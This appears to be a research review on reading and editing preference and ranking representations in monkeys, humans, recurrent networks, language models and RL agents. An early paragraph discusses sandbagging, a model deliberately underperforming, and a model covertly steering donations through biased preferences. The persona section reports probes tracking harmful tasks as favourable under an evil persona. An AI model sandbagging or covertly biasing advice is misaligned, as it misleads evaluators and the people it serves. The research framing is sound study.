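Even changing the kind of choice can change what a model appears to value. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences from elicitation tasks with choices in three games that set a player's own payoff against other interests. In the control condition, the models appeared less concerned for other players and the environment in the games than in elicitation, and they favoured their own payoff more strongly than expected. Choices in one game were useful for predicting choices in another. Some of the mismatch between elicitation and games could come from poor decisions rather than different values, because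 a model in a game also has to work out what its moves will lead to.

Slama and colleagues were interested in sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, because a model could sandbag strategically only if its preferences influenced its behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern, since the preferences they measured did not motivate the models. That conclusion is reasonable for risks that depend on a model working harder towards an outcome it prefers, but it doesn't cover biased advice. For example, a model that ranks people of one nationality above another could steer donations towards the higher-ranked group while writing equally well for everyone.

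## What recordings, probes and interventions add

The ordering, item-value and learned-ranking accounts all place the items on one scale, so they predict much the same choices. Recording from a brain, or reading and editing a network's activity, might show which account is right. So far, these methods have worked better for narrower questions, such as whether a particular signal affects the learner's choices.

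### Neurons that follow rank and distance

In *Learned Representation of Implied Serial Order in Posterior Parietal Cortex*, Munoz, Jensen and colleagues (2020) recorded 117 neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of two macaques. This area processes spatial relations, so it is a natural place to look for a mental line. In each session the monkeys saw seven new photographs, first one at a time and then in pairs, and chose one from each pair by moving their eyes to it. Their accuracy rose from chance to about 75%, and they learned fastest in the first 250 paired trials.

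The neurons' firing varied with symbolic distance, the difference between the two items' ranks, and with joint rank, the sum of those ranks. Together these numbers identify both ranks. For B (rank 2) and D (rank 4), the sum is 6 and the difference is 2, so the ranks are (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and (6 − 2)/2 = 2. Most neurons followed the sum more closely than the difference, which the team hadn't expected, since the sum doesn't indicate which item to choose. Both effects were moderate (roughly 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1), but much larger than the effect of whether the monkey chose correctly (at most 0.04).

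Signals for single pictures were less stable. The neurons didn't respond differently to different pictures at the start of a session. Some did during the first 250 paired trials, then stopped once accuracy levelled off. Munoz and colleagues interpret this as a temporary record of list position. However, they compared each neuron's strongest and weakest responses to the pictures, which doesn't show that its firing changed step by step with rank. If this region stored the list, the signal should also have lasted as long as the monkeys knew the list. The region may instead compare positions that another region stores.

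The team found few signs of simple reward learning. The monkeys chose a picture 51% of the time whether or not their last choice of it had earned a reward, and a reward on one trial hardly changed the neurons' firing on the next. This counts against a learner that reacts strongly to its latest reward, but the monkeys could still have slowly built up a strength for each picture. They trained on all 21 pairs, so each picture's share of wins matched its rank, and sums and differences of strengths would look like sums and differences of ranks. Recording the same neurons while lower-ranked pictures earned more water would help to separate strength from rank.

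### One set of examples, many rankings

Recordings are easier to interpret when learners disagree about the order, because the signal should then differ between them. Dongning Liu, Muzhi Wang and Huan Luo produced such disagreement in *Human brains construct individualized global rankings from identical few-shot learning input*. They took eight of the 28 possible pairs from a hidden order of eight pictures and showed people each pair four times, with two bars indicating how far apart the pictures were in the order. People then judged all 28 pairs ten times each without feedback.

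The eight pairs were enough to recover the whole order. If the pictures are numbered from 1 (lowest) to 8, the pairs form a ring: 1–6–4–7–3–2–5–8 and back to 1. Picture 6 is five units above picture 1, picture 4 is two below picture 6, and so on around the ring, and these distances fix every position. But someone who remembered only which picture was higher in each pair couldn't tell whether 3 or 4 ranked higher.

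Average accuracy on that pair was 67%, but few people scored near the average, since some were right almost every time and others were almost always wrong. Of the 77 people, eight ranked every pair correctly, 64 followed a wrong ranking without loops, and five made choices that contained loops. In simulations of Q-learning and several other models, wrong answers mostly came from random variation around the correct order.

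Liu and colleagues conclude that people actively impose a single order on sparse evidence. The lack of loops in people's choices is good evidence that they used something like one position per picture, but it doesn't show how they formed those positions. A learner could misremember some of the pairs, settle on one score per picture and then choose with little noise. Such a learner would also make stable errors without loops, and the simulated models didn't include such differences in memory between people.

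Another 27 people did the task while the team recorded their brains' magnetic fields. Before learning, they saw the pictures one after another and judged whether each object was larger in real life than the one before. After learning, they compared the pictures in the same way, but by the new ranking. The team measured how similar the brain's responses were for each pair of pictures, and tested whether pictures close together in a person's own ranking produced similar responses.

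The recorded signal reflected the learned ranking between 685 and 775 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and only after learning. Real-world size affected the signal much earlier, from 240 milliseconds. When the researchers swapped the rankings between people, the rankings fit the signal less well (p = 0.01), so the signal followed each person's own order.

The effect is fragile. It was significant (p = 0.041) only after the team subtracted the measurements from before learning. Without that step p was 0.13, and keeping the step but including three people who had failed to learn gave p = 0.089. The signal also came late enough that it could partly reflect the answer a person was preparing, since a high-ranked picture usually calls for the answer "higher".

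### Different solutions in trained networks

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, as Kenneth Kay and colleagues did in *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task*. They trained recurrent networks, whose units feed activity back to one another and can therefore hold information over time. The networks received one of seven items as input and, after a delay, a second item.

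In half of the networks, training could change both the connections that brought in the items and those among the units. In the other half, the incoming connections stayed random. The team also varied the penalties on large weights and activity, and the strength of the starting connections. All 2,000 networks in the main comparison learned the premise pairs. Under the strictest settings, all 400 networks also got every untrained pair right. Under the loosest, 162 of the 200 fully trained networks did, compared with only 65 of the 200 with random incoming connections.

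Most strictly constrained networks with trainable inputs used a form of subtraction. Suppose the items' scores run from 3 for A down to −3 for G. The network compares B with D as follows:

1. B appears and moves the activity to 2 along a line.
2. During the delay the activity turns through about half a circle, which takes it to −2.
3. D appears and adds its score of 0, so the total is −2.
4. A negative total means that the first item ranks higher, so the network picks B.

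If D comes first, the total is 2 and the network picks the second item, again B. The total is always the second score minus the first, so items further apart in the ordering produce a stronger signal.

Networks with random incoming connections can't begin this way, because each item pushes the activity in an unrelated direction, so the connections among their units have to arrange the items during the delay. Under strict settings, the items still ended up close to a line. Under loose settings, they often lay along a curve, sometimes folded into a V. A researcher looking only for a straight line could miss an order that the network was using.

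All the successful networks showed distance and end effects, so these effects couldn't distinguish the solutions, but the timing of responses to end items could. The subtracting networks weakened the signal for an end item during the delay and responded faster when A or G came second. Most of the others strengthened it and responded faster when A or G came first.

Kay and colleagues then gave the same task to 392 people online and analysed the 292 who did better than chance by the end of training. Of these, 189 were faster when the end item came first and 103 when it came second. The difference was statistically clear for 48% of the first group and 6% of the second. This is good evidence that most people don't solve the task as the subtracting networks do, though a few might. It doesn't rule out a learned line in general, since the networks that matched people most closely had trainable inputs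 and intermediate settings. Kay and colleagues knew to compare these response times because they had looked inside the networks.

### A direction for task preferences

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a similar scale of preferences in two language models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They had each model repeatedly choose which of two tasks to do, from a pool of 6,000 that included maths problems, everyday requests and harmful requests. They fitted one utility to each task, as Mazeika and colleagues had done for outcomes, then fitted a linear probe to predict this utility from the model's activity just after it read the task.

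| Correlation between probe and utility | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| New tasks on a topic left out of the fitting | 0.83 | 0.87 |

A probe could do well just by recognising the type of task. If a model tends to choose maths tasks, for example, a probe that detects maths will predict some of its choices. The team therefore fitted the same kind of probe to a separate text encoder, a network that converts a text into numbers summarising its content. Probes fitted to both language models' activity predicted better than the encoder probe, and their advantage grew when they were tested on topics left out of training. The encoder probe still did fairly well, and in one comparison it separated harmful from harmless requests better than the models' probes did.

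A stronger control keeps the task the same and changes the preference. When a prompt told the model that it adored or hated cheese, for example, the probe's scores for tasks about cheese changed with the model's choices (a correlation of about 0.95). Another test changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography to give the model a new interest or dislike. When the two versions were compared, the probe identified the matching task as the most affected of 50 in 36 of 40 cases for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

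The team also asked the models to play an evil character who enjoys cruelty. They used the probe to score 500 harmful requests, each with an answer already supplied, and harmless versions on the same topics. Under Gemma's default persona, the harmful versions scored 4.52 lower on average than the harmless ones, but under the evil persona they scored 1.15 higher. The encoder's probe scored them lower under both personas, by 3.23 under the default and 1.01 under the evil one. On Qwen, the gap narrowed under the evil persona but didn't change sign.

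These results suggest that the probe tracks how favourable a task is to the character the model is playing, but this may not hold for characters created by further training. After the team fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, the original model's probe barely correlated with the new preferences (−0.10).

### Pushing a choice and removing the direction

Gilg and colleagues tested whether the direction affects choices by adding it to Gemma's activity at the words of one task and subtracting it at the words of the other. Gemma's rate of choosing the steered task rose from about 1% under strong negative steering to 99% under strong positive steering. A random direction of the same strength had no effect.

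The same method failed on Qwen. In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, steering at the usual strength moved choices by at most about six percentage points, even though Qwen's probe was the more accurate of the two. Qwen sends each token through only some of its parts, which may make it harder to steer with one direction. A direction in a model's activity can therefore predict its preferences very accurately while giving a researcher little control over them.

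Removing the preference direction from Gemma hardly changed its choices, which matched the original ones on 98% to 99% of pairs, while removing a random direction reduced agreement to between 75% and 97%. By contrast, erasing the rank direction in Qwen3-32B had worsened its answers about familiar orders. Gemma can evidently choose without the preference direction, perhaps because other directions carry the same information. New probes still worked on familiar topics after the removal, but they generalised poorly to new topics.

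Removing the signal, unlike steering it, tests whether a choice normally depends on it. The 99% figure is strong evidence that the signal can influence Gemma's choices, but it doesn't show that Gemma's ordinary choices come from a single scale.

### Why a probe returns a scale

A linear probe calculates a score for each option,

score = w · x + b,

where x is the network's activity, w the fitted direction and b a constant. Any set of scores puts the options in order. If researchers fit the probe to utilities, they will get a scale even when the model's choices don't follow one.

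Suppose a model chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and C over A 60% of the time. The table shows the approximate result of fitting one utility to each option, assuming equal noise.

| Choice | Model's actual rate | Rate from the fitted utilities |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 60% |
| B over C | 90% | 60% |
| A over C | 40% | 70% |

A perfect probe for these utilities would rank the options A, B, C and miss that the model usually prefers C to A, because fitting the utilities had already removed this loop. Before fitting a probe to the utilities, researchers should check how well they reproduce the original choices.

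Fitting a linear probe directly to pairs doesn't solve the problem. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, points out that scoring the difference between two options is the same as scoring each one and subtracting:

w · (x(A) − x(B)) = w · x(A) − w · x(B).

A better test compares two nonlinear probes, one that scores each option separately and one that takes both options together. If the second does clearly better, the activity contains information about the pair that separate scores don't capture. This wouldn't prove that the model uses that information.

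A probe can also make the opposite error and capture only part of a richer representation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that a linear probe finds the single most predictive direction even when several directions together would describe the quantity better. Probes fitted to different data may then find different directions, which is another reason to be cautious about Singh's separate directions for digits, months and sizes.

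### A correction to published probe results

Kirin's paper corrects its first version, which had reported reading human preferences from Ouro-2.6B-Thinking with remarkable accuracy. Ouro is a looped transformer that passes each token through the same layers four times. The data were pairs of replies to the same request, each labelled with the reply a person had preferred, which was not necessarily the one the model preferred.

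| Method | First version | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Trained nonlinear evaluator | 95.2% | 64.7% |
| Linear probe on the difference between replies | 84.5% | 61.5% |
| Linear probe labelling single replies | 21.75% | 54.9% |

The evaluator had learned to favour whichever reply came first, and the original test always put the preferred reply first. It scored 94.9% in a rerun of that test, but only 19.2% when Kirin swapped the replies. Averaging its scores over both orders gave the corrected figure.

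The linear probes' training and test data overlapped. For one probe, each pair of replies produced two rows, one for the difference between the replies and one for the same difference with its sign reversed. Random splitting often put one row in the training set and the other in the test set, so a probe that had memorised the first automatically got the second right. The other linear probe had often been trained on the other reply from the same conversation, which had the opposite label, so it mislabelled the test reply.

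The first version treated the gap between the two linear probes as evidence that the network stores preference as a comparison between replies. When Kirin kept both rows from each pair in the same set and had both probes rank the same pairs, the gap shrank to 0.7 points. The results from the nonlinear readers were also inconclusive. The one that read both replies together scored 65.6% and the one that scored them separately got 64.9%, with a 95% interval of 0.0 to 1.4 points for the difference.

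Kirin found another error in the second version. The software had shortened long conversations by cutting off the end, where the two replies differed, so the two inputs became identical in 615 of the 8,000 test pairs. The scoring counted all of these as mistakes, along with 34 pairs whose texts were the same to begin with. Correcting this raised the probe's accuracy by four to five points.

Gilg and colleagues' design avoids the first two problems because they randomised the order of the tasks and tested the probe on different tasks, taken from a separate round of choices. The correction is a bigger concern for studies that split their data by comparison, since the same option can then appear in both the training and test sets.

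### Goals in reinforcement-learning agents

Goals are harder to study than stated preferences because an agent shows them through long sequences of actions. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, provide the best test of a graded order among goals. They trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Twelve agents had a single goal, and the other 96 had one goal followed by another. None of these agents had to choose between two objects during training.

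Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 attempts per pair. They fitted one score per object to three quarters of the pairs, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice for about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents had therefore developed an approximate ranking of the objects, most of which had never been their goal.

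Brown and Young explain the ranking by the features objects share. In their model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training raises both until the goal's value is high enough. As in the Rescorla–Wagner model, features that appear together share the increase in value. Suppose the goal's value has to reach 4 and shape gains value three times as fast as colour. The table shows a simplified version of the model, in which an agent trains on red crosses and then on black crosses.

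| Object | After red crosses | After black crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 4 | 4.75 |
| Black cross | 3 | 4 |
| Red ring | 1 | 1 |
| Black ring | 0 | 0.25 |

The first stage gives "cross" a value of 3 and "red" a value of 1. In the second stage, a black cross is already worth 3, so training adds only 1 more, with 0.75 going to "cross" and 0.25 to "black". The agent still prefers red crosses, although its latest training rewarded only black ones. In the real agents, values from the first stage also persisted, and a feature that both goals shared limited what the agent learned about the new feature.

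Like accuracy on held-out preferences, the 90% figure doesn't reflect how often the agent made each choice. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each sequence of goals. Their evidence is entirely behavioural, because they fitted the values in their model to choices and didn't look for them inside the agents.

Other researchers have read and edited agents' internal states, but without testing a ranking. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. For each square, their probes predicted from the agent's internal state whether it would later push a box off that square and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, a control much like Gilg and colleagues' text encoder. Editing the plans also redirected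 the agent. But these plans describe how the agent will get boxes onto targets, and the game gives it no reason to rank one target above another.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) comes closer to editing a goal. The agent moved through four connected rooms towards a goal location that the researchers specified. The researchers changed its internal representation of one patch of floor to match that of the goal, and the agent often made a detour through the patch, even on trips where it reached the real goal. The agent is evidently drawn to places that it represents as similar to the goal. The experiment didn't compare several goals of different value.

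Some researchers doubt that goals can be read from a network at all. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes an experiment in which up to 1,000 small networks were each trained on one of two tasks. Neither linear nor nonlinear probes could tell from the weights which task a network had learned. This is a reason to doubt that a goal has a universal signature, since different networks can store the same solution in different ways. It is a weaker objection to fitting a probe to one network's activity and then testing the result by intervention.

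No study seems to have read or edited a graded order among goals inside a reinforcement-learning agent yet. Brown and Young's agents would be good subjects, because their rankings are already known from behaviour. Researchers could fit a probe to the values of some objects and test it on others. They could then raise the internal value of a low-ranked object and see whether the agent heads for it instead of the objects it previously preferred.
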